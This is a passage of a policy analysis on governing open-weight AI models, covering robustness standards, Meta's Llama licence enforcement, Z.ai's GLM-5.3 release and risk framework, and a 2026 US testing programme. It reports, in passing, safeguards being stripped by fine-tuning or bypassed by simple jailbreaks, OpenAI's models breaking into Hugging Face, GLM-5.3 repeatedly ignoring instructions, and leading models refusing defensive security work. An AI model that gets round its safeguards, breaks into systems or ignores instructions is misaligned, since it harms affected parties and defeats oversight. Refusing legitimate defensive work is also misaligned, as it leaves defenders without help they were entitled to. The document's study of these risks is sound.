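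The most serious gap for anyone writing a robustness rule is in testing. Researchers measure resistance in steps, tokens, compute or effort, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Hossain and colleagues report that a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after a deliberately weak attack, but was largely ineffective against a full-strength one. The same model could therefore pass or fail a legal test depending on which attack the regulator chose.

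Developers also report little about the methods that do exist. Casper and colleagues surveyed ten popular language model families. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to invest in such methods. A year later, Tse and colleagues wrote that some newer ideas for building safety into a model are promising, but that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models.

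### Three possible standards

Whether an open-weight model can meet a robustness standard depends on what the standard compares.

| Standard | What the developer must show | How an open-weight model fares |
|---|---|---|
| Equal robustness to each model's realistic attacker | The safeguards hold for a stated amount of effort by the people likely to attack that model | A filtered model might pass against amateurs; none has passed against a capable attacker with the right data |
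| Equal residual risk | The danger left after all precautions is no greater than the law accepts from a hosted model | It passes if it is too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards; otherwise it will usually fail |
| Best available practice | The developer used the best precautions available for that kind of release | It can pass, even if it is still dangerous |

Qi and colleagues point to burglary ratings for safes as a useful model for a standard based on realistic attackers. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can ever break in. An AI standard could likewise require a safeguard to hold against, say, an attacker with $10,000 and a month to spend.

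That attacker would target a hosted model by writing prompts, opening new accounts and perhaps using a fine-tuning service. With an open-weight model, the same person could also change the weights and try as often as they liked without anyone noticing. The standard is therefore harder for open models to meet, but a hosted model also fails it if an amateur can jailbreak it in an afternoon. A regulator that overlooked this would be applying the double standard that open developers complain about.

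This approach measures only how hard a safeguard is to break, not how much harm follows when it breaks. A harmless model with weak refusals would therefore fail, while a dangerous one with slightly stronger protection would pass.

Residual risk takes the consequences into account. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with an attack. If the model is hosted and each has a 1% chance of getting that help before the host patches the flaw or closes the account, about ten will get it. If the model is open-weight, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and post the result for all 1,000 to use. Making the removal cost $50, or even $22,000, does little to reduce that number, because only one person has to pay.

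But if the open model lacks the dangerous ability, it helps nobody, while a more capable hosted model still helps ten people. Under this standard, a regulator could reasonably accept the open release and restrict the hosted one. The standard is therefore the best answer to the double-standard objection, since every successful jailbreak counts against the host. An open developer could use worst-case testing to show that its model is weak enough.

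A robustness standard is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows how large the actual risks are. Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmarks translate their models' scores into biological risk, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Regulators and developers deciding whether to publish would both have to use a good deal of judgement.

A standard of best available practice would be easier to apply because it concerns what the developer did. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers consider it especially important for open-weight models that developers select training data carefully and let outsiders with full access audit the model. Developers could also use a newer technique, described by Maiwald and colleagues, that confines dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the network. A company could then host the complete model for trusted users and publish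 a version without that part.

This standard is the most lenient for open developers because it never requires the impossible. It would also improve on current practice, since few developers report using these measures. But the institute warns that no existing method offers a hard guarantee of safety. A company could filter its data, pay for an audit and still publish a model that someone can make dangerous with a few hours of computing. Hosts would benefit from the same leniency if all their filters were equally poor. Best practice is therefore a sensible minimum for every developer, but meeting it is a poor reason to allow the release of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards.

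## Meta's Llama licence: forbidding uses instead of monitoring them

A developer that can't watch or filter what people do with its published weights can still forbid certain uses in the licence. Meta did this with Llama, the family of open-weight models it began releasing in February 2023. The licence gives Meta a legal claim against people who break the terms, but no technical control over downloaded copies. The claim is useful only if Meta learns of the breach, knows who is responsible and can persuade a court that the terms bind them.

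### How the licence is meant to work

The licence requires users to follow a separate document, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy forbids creating malware, for example, and any use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also forbids intentionally removing the model's safety measures.

Llama models are trained to refuse many of the uses that the licence bans. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the harms Meta wanted to reduce by training Llama 2 closely match the uses its licence forbids. The licence still applies after someone removes the refusals by fine-tuning, and the Llama 4 policy also forbids that fine-tuning.

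Anyone who receives the model is supposed to receive the terms with it. Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement and a notice of Meta's copyright. Later versions, such as the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, also require people who share a derivative to give it a name beginning with "Llama", which makes derivatives easier to recognise.

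Meta "may terminate" the agreement if someone breaks its terms, and after termination the user must delete the model and stop using it, according to the text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. Unlike the GPL, the licence doesn't end automatically when someone breaks the terms.

The other main family is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, which any developer can adopt. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes them as extending traditional open-source licences with bans on uses such as surveillance and generating misinformation. The best-known model released under one is Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022. Anyone who redistributes it must include the same bans in their agreement with the next user.

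Stable Diffusion's licence also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. This clause is the closest a licence comes to replacing the host's power to patch a model, but the developer can't check whether anyone has updated.

RAIL terms can conflict with other licences. ccBT, a small software project, applies both a RAIL licence and the GPL and tells users to obey both. The GPL lets people use a program for any purpose, but the RAIL licence bans some uses. A model whose licence bans certain uses may also lose the EU's open-source exemption.

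### The Chinese military researchers

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military tool they had built by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on November 1, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that the tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and inform operational decisions.

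*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" and describes other Chinese defence researchers using Llama. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming strategies in simulated air combat, which raised their system's score by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO, which is under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises.

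These papers are better evidence that people ignored the licence than that Llama gave China's military an important new ability. ChatBIT's developers used only 100,000 military dialogue records, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much that could have achieved. Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do, and it is unclear from the paper whether anyone had put it into service.

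Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It could have terminated the researchers' licence and told them to delete the model, but it had no way to check whether they did. A US court order would have had little effect on a military laboratory in China.

Meta would also have had to work out which agreement the researchers had broken. Reuters called the base model Llama 2 and dated its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung's account also calls the model Llama 2 but cites the February 2023 paper that introduced the original Llama, which Meta had released for research and non-commercial use.

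### Meta's exception for allied governments

On November 4, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir among Meta's partners. Another partner, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's licence prohibited military use.

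Meta soon made the same offer to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended it to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions. The policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still forbids military use, so these governments presumably rely on separate permission.

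In November 2024, Meta partly waived its ban on military use, allowing allied armies to use Llama while still forbidding rival ones. Meta may excuse anyone it likes from its own terms, and this exception is consistent. But it shows that the list of bans is company policy, which Meta can change whenever it wants. A regulator that counted the military ban as a safeguard in October would have been relying on a rule that Meta relaxed a month later.

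### Finding the breach and the person responsible

Downloaded weights don't send Meta any information about how they are used. ChatBIT became known because its developers published a paper about it, and a laboratory that kept the same work secret would probably have escaped notice.

Models with their refusals removed are easier to find, because people often post them publicly. If such a model is based on Llama 4, Meta can find the breach by searching. But many derivatives are harder to trace, because only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face name the model they are based on, according to Jewitt and colleagues.

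Meta then has to identify the person responsible. ChatBIT's developers signed their paper, but many uploaders and downloaders are anonymous. A developer can ask people to register before downloading, but that doesn't cover people who get the model elsewhere. Unsloth AI's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, is another company's converted copy of a model Meta released in October 2026. It carries the name of Meta's licence, but people can get the files without dealing with Meta.

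### Whether Meta has a right to enforce

If Meta knew who had broken the terms, it could sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. Copyright would be more useful because it binds everyone, including people who have never seen the licence, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

Copyright may not protect model weights at all. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that it mostly doesn't, because US copyright protects the creative work of human authors, while an automated training process sets the numbers in a model. Without copyright, nobody needs Meta's permission to copy the weights, and a person who got them from a third party without accepting the licence terms might have no obligations to Meta.

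Jewitt and colleagues cite two cases in which courts enforced open-source licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US court treated a licence's conditions as enforceable under copyright law. In 2024, a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating the GPL. But both cases concerned software that people had written, so they don't settle whether copyright covers model weights. Copyright may well protect Meta's own code and documentation, but a user can run the weights with somebody else's software.

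A contract claim has problems too. Federal copyright law can override state contract law where a contract tries to create something like copyright, and Henderson and Lemley think this could defeat some claims over AI terms. Meta would also struggle to show a financial loss, because it gives the model away. If a licensee used Llama to spread disinformation, the main victims would be people who have no contract with the licensee.

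Nobody knows whether a court would enforce a licence's use restrictions, because developers haven't sued over violations. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, some companies had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. Suspending an account works only when the developer hosts the model.

Even if Meta won, the judgment would bind only the people it had sued. Meta could ask download sites to remove other copies, but the usual legal procedure for that is a copyright complaint, which raises the same doubt about whether copyright covers weights. A site could still remove the files under its own rules.

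Henderson and Lemley think courts have good reason not to enforce many of these terms, because the terms discourage honest research and restrict competition. Read literally, for example, Llama 4's ban on removing safety measures forbids outside researchers from running the fine-tuning attacks that have exposed weak safeguards in other models. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) consider a stronger response, which would void problematic terms and penalise companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Such a penalty would discourage developers from publishing long lists of bans they cannot enforce.

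### Whether the terms reach later users

A use ban can influence only people who know about it. The best recent evidence on how well licence terms carry over comes from Jewitt and colleagues, who traced datasets and models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub.

The researchers studied permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD), which allow almost any use as long as people pass on the licence text and copyright notice. They selected cases in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled with one of these licences, then checked whether each included the full licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

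| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both. None of Meta's permissively labelled releases in the sample contained the full licence text.

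Jewitt and colleagues then checked whether copyright notices survived further use for the few datasets and models that did have both. Models kept the notice from their training data in 16 of 58 cases (27.59%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%).

The figure for applications probably overstates how often people break the rules. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a particular model. Such a program may download the model from Hugging Face when it runs. If so, its developer hasn't redistributed the model and may not have to include the notice. Even so, users would be unlikely to learn the model's terms from the application.

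The study didn't cover Llama or RAIL licences, so it can't show how often people leave out use bans when they release derivatives. They may pass on Meta's terms more often, since those terms are more conspicuous and companies have more to lose by ignoring them. But if people so often omit a short standard text that is easy to include, a developer shouldn't assume that a list of bans will reach everyone who uses a derivative.

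GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file, while Hugging Face shows the licence as a label on the model's page. As a partial remedy, a download site could automatically attach the full licence text to every model.

### What such a licence can still do

The main argument for use-restricting licences is that they influence companies that want to obey the law. These companies can read which uses the developer forbids, and their lawyers would usually rather comply than test whether copyright protects model weights. The security company CrowdStrike, for instance, reproduces Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* in its product documentation. Such a company has a known address and assets, and it has probably accepted the terms, so Meta could bring at least a contract claim against it.

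Licences can also set a norm for hosting companies. Databricks, which runs models for business customers, lists the licence and acceptable use policy for each Llama model it offers and makes its customers responsible for complying. A host's agreement with its customers doesn't depend on copyright in the weights, and the host can cut off a customer who breaks it. Hosts could therefore enforce Meta's bans on their own servers if they looked for violations as well as making customers responsible for complying.

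The licence's bans do little to stop the most dangerous users. Someone planning a biological attack is prepared to commit a far more serious offence than breaching a licence, and can run the model privately.

### The move to permissive licences

Many developers have stopped listing forbidden uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use, among other things, but chose the MIT licence for R1 a month later. Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. In the United States, OpenAI chose the same licence for gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines Lab for Inkling.

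Meta has partly followed them. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models. It quotes Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, calling the new terms "markedly different from Llama". Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case for American open models in an essay published the same day.

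Meta kept more control over its larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement mentions the licence only when discussing commercial use. Its discussion of safety covers extra training and tests against Meta's own release thresholds.

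Competition therefore discourages developers from banning uses, because businesses can choose a similar model without the bans. The bans are also unlikely to stop dangerous users while comparable models are available under permissive terms.

### How much credit a regulator should give

A regulator assessing an open-weight release could give a licence some credit, depending on what the developer claims it will achieve.

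| The developer's claim | Reasonable credit |
|---|---|
| Users will know which uses it forbids | Yes, if the full text comes with every official copy and the developer checks popular derivatives |
| Businesses will mostly comply | Some, if the developer accepts reports of breaches and can show that it acts on them |
| Hosting companies will enforce the bans | Some, if the main hosts have agreed to look for violations and cut off customers |
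| The bans will stop determined attackers | None |

The last row matters most for severe risks. In a worst-case test like OpenAI's, the developer should assume the attacker ignores the licence. A model that is too dangerous to publish under Apache 2.0 would also be too dangerous to publish under Llama's terms.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit them by statute. A statute would apply to someone who downloaded a model anonymously, whether or not copyright covered the weights, and a company couldn't waive it for favoured customers. Prosecutors can also search premises and compel people to hand over evidence, which Meta can't do on its own. They would still need a reason to suspect a particular person, which they may not have if that person runs the model privately.

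## Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a risk framework written for open weights

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 deals directly with the developer's loss of control over published weights. They took an existing set of safety procedures, marked the ones that work only if the developer hosts the model, and rewrote those. Earlier that year, Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills.

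The framework is voluntary. It covers only open-weight models whose abilities in a dangerous field approach or match the frontier.

Tse and colleagues started from a general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published in July. They went through its six stages, from identifying risks to assigning responsibility for them, looking for procedures that assume a developer can limit access, monitor use or roll back a release. The most serious losses were among the measures for models of intermediate risk, where the general framework relied on three things:

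- identity checks on users
- restrictions on what users can send to the model and what it can send back
- oversight of where and how people deploy the model.

A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights.

### What replaces the lost controls

The main replacement is a lower threshold for danger. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because a host's filters and account checks absorb some of the risk. To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, a developer considers four factors together:

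- **Deployment environment:** where the model will run, and what oversight it will have there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to groups with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when its environment, likely attackers and capability together create more risk than society's resilience can absorb.

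The relevant capability of an open-weight model is the most a well-resourced group could get out of its weights. The developer therefore has to test its own model by attacking it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues call such tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They want auditors to have full access to the weights and developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the form of release changes. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't clearly require a company to repeat tests if it hosts a model first and publishes the weights later.

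Precautions also move to different stages. Before release, the developer relies mainly on filtering its training data. After release, download sites and hosting companies take over the identity checks and monitoring.

The result of the assessment is one of three zones.

| Zone | What it means | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and a way to receive feedback |
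| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Restricts or stages the release, for example by offering an API while it evaluates publication |
| Red | The model has crossed a red line for an unacceptable outcome | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

### One capability in two zones

Suppose two companies each train a model that can find a new flaw in common server software and write a working attack on it within a few hours. One company will host its model and the other wants to publish the weights.

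| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The company's servers, with filters and logs | Any computer, with whatever filters the user keeps |
| Threat source | Customers who get past the account checks and filters | Anyone, including skilled teams that can retrain the model and share the result |
| Enabling capability | What the model does with its safeguards running | The most it can do after retraining |
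| Societal resilience | Software makers still have flaws to fix | The same, though more defenders can use the model |
| Likely zone | Yellow | Red |

The host could let only verified security firms use the model to write attacks and could close any account that misused it. Those precautions might make the risk tolerable. The other company could take neither after publication, so it should suspend the release. It could still move into the yellow zone by hosting the model or limiting downloads to approved users.

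The answer could change later even if the model stays the same. If defenders spent six months fixing flaws with the help of similar tools, society might be resilient enough for the company to publish the weights. Open models can help with this defensive work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because leading American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

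The framework is much less helpful if a developer decides after publication that its model belongs in the red zone. Tse and colleagues accept that nobody can reverse the release, and call for a shift to "ecosystem-level responses". Elsewhere they describe measures that could serve this purpose, such as monitoring by hosting companies, shared warnings about incidents and methods for tracing modified versions. They don't specify who should take charge, how quickly, or what happens if a host refuses to cooperate.

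### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It built the model by further training GLM-5.2, released in June, in simulated working environments. Some of this training was meant to make the model better at finding security flaws, but Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

Z.ai's own tests compared it with Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

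| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Developing attacks on real flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but considerably worse at exploiting them.

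Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would wait about two weeks to publish the weights while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Tse and colleagues, citing Z.ai's statement of August 14, describe a release in three steps: vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, Z.ai widened access and opened the API, and it published the weights only after finishing its evaluations and preparations.

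Z.ai's testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, among them Qi An Xin and Venustech. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

The steps overlapped more than this account suggests. SiliconANGLE reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These customers presumably got the model with its safeguards on and without the restricted functions, but they weren't a small group of vetted partners.

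The statement that Tse and colleagues cite also came out before the weights did, so it is evidence that Z.ai intended to finish its evaluations first, but it can't confirm that the company did. Z.ai's staff helped write the framework and would know, but outsiders have to rely on what they say.

A two-week gap wasn't unusual. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. But Z.ai's reason seems to have been new. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner later gave feedback on the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai.

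Two weeks is about ten working days, half the time the EU's Code of Practice considers suitable for most outside evaluations, although Z.ai's partners may have started before the announcement. The delay could also give software makers a short head start on fixing the flaws the partners had found. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once it was published.

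### What outside evaluators found

Most of the detailed outside assessments appeared in September and October. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells hosted models, so it had a stake in the outcome.

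The weak safeguards also matter less than they seem to, because a capable attacker could have removed stronger ones from the published weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had pointed this out about the previous model, GLM-5.2. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards, even when intact, allowed the model to help develop attacks.

The capability results are more useful and broadly agree with Z.ai's own. Fasano and colleagues report that on September 17 CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by Irregular, a security research firm, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In November, 日本時事新聞's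 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute had found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

### Whether the release met the framework's standard

The framework came after the release, so Z.ai wasn't bound by it in August. But Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of careful release, so it is fair to compare the release with the framework.

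Under Tse and colleagues' own table, a developer should publish freely only if the risk is broadly acceptable even from a maliciously fine-tuned version. Z.ai's model card gives many capability test results but none from the security assessments that justified the delay, and it doesn't mention a test of a fine-tuned version. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or, if it began in the yellow zone, what changed in two weeks to make publication acceptable.

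Z.ai's training methods also conflict with the framework. Tse and colleagues favour keeping dangerous skills out of a model during training. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, then added safeguards to try to manage the consequences. Its reason was defensive, as it argued that small security teams and open-source projects should have the same tools as the organisations Anthropic selects. That may be a good reason to accept the risk, but weighing the risk against the benefit requires an estimate of the risk.

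If Z.ai reclassified GLM-5.3 as red, it would have little hope of retrieving the copies. The model's page on Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the framework

The framework's best feature is that a developer can meet nearly all of its requirements before publishing a model. Its conditions are also demanding for a document that a developer of open-weight models helped write. Full-access audits and hostile fine-tuning are expensive, and lower thresholds would sometimes stop a company from publishing a model that its competitors could host.

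Z.ai's involvement is still a reason for caution. Three of the eight named contributors work there, and the framework describes GLM-5.3's release without mentioning the outside tests of its safeguards. Concordia AI kept more distance from the developer in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), for which DeepSeek paid a fee that didn't depend on the results and had no right to review or veto them. A similar assessment of GLM-5.3 would be better evidence than a framework written jointly with its developer.

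The thresholds are a more basic problem, because Tse and colleagues ask for "a holistic judgment" and give no numbers for how much lower an open-weight model's threshold should be. Two developers could follow the framework honestly and put the same model in different zones. A developer that wanted to release a model could also choose a favorable estimate of society's resilience, the hardest factor to measure. Any precise number would be partly arbitrary for now, but developers could at least write down their thresholds before testing and publish them with the results.

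The same vagueness affects how much testing a model needs. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and lighter checks for those well below it. GLM-5.3 slightly exceeded Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, so its category depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that a developer could describe as near the frontier or well below it.

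Finally, the framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than hosting does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They are probably right that publication doesn't in itself make a model more likely to disobey, but only a host can correct or withdraw a disobedient model everywhere. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, a tendency that could become dangerous in a more capable model. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to assess this risk anyway.

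### What Chinese standards bodies ask

Official Chinese guidance is less demanding of open-weight developers than the framework is. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for unexpected abilities.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, gives more specific advice. Its AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 on September 14, 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants model developers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules. They should tell users about a model's risks, explain the security responsibilities that come with downloading it, and specify prohibited uses.

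A developer can do all of this without controlling the model after release. But the advice works only on users who read the warnings and want to comply, so it has the same limits as Meta's Llama licence. It also fits poorly with the licences that Chinese developers now prefer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which doesn't forbid any use, so the company would have to put any prohibitions in the documentation, where they would have less legal force.

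China may adopt stricter rules. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change might be imminent as Chinese models approached the frontier. A few days later, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models, while Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from openness. Such limits would have to take effect before a model is published, because a file that anyone in China can download will soon be available abroad.

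## The 2026 US testing programme and its exemption for American open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, while Beijing was considering limits on China's best open models, the US government set up a voluntary programme to test powerful models before release. According to press reports, the programme covers the leading hosted models and exempts American open-weight ones. The EU, by contrast, excludes the most capable models from its open-source exemption.

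Unlike the rules at issue in other disputes over open weights, testing before release doesn't require the developer to control the model afterwards. An open-weight developer can let the government test a model before anyone downloads it, so an inability to comply can't justify the exemption.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

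The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for releasing models in stages. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

The order doesn't mention open weights. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for publishing or distributing a model.

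The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order never defines a covered frontier model. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the agencies set narrow criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors.

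Developers may feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The government could get this result only because Anthropic hosted the models.

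### What is official and what rests on unnamed sources

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework. It didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials discussed the framework with leading AI companies the next day. They had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

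The exemption became public through anonymous sources. Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that, under the framework, the government asks for a model only if it is closed, American and state of the art at hacking (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). Three people gave POLITICO a similar account (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

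The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing American press reports, said that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jumped, so the exemption may be temporary.

| Feature of the programme | Basis |
|---|---|
| A classified hacking benchmark, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered | Text of the order |
| Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | Text of the order |
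| No mandatory licensing under the order's section on frontier models | Text of the order |
| A finished framework in early August | White House statement |
| Coverage of closed American models only | Unnamed sources |
| An exemption for open-weight models | Unnamed sources |
| Possible review of open-weight models later | Unnamed sources |

Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. They also thought companies and the White House might interpret "state of the art" differently.

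Several groups have tried to get the document. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal agencies and offices on September 1 for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On September 9, a coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

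The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month. But in early November it declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The secrecy of the rules also matters to exempt developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its August preview. If an open-weight developer can lose its exemption when its models improve, it needs to know what level of capability would end the exemption, but it may never have seen the rules.

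### Foreign open-weight models

The framework covers only American models, so Chinese models appear to fall outside it whether or not their developers publish the weights. Even if it covered them, a Chinese company would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model.

The US government tests Chinese open-weight models after release. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. It found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The order allows 30 days before a release, so a useful assessment could probably fit into that time.

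In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order. Whether or not they had, CAISI published these findings on Chinese models soon afterward.

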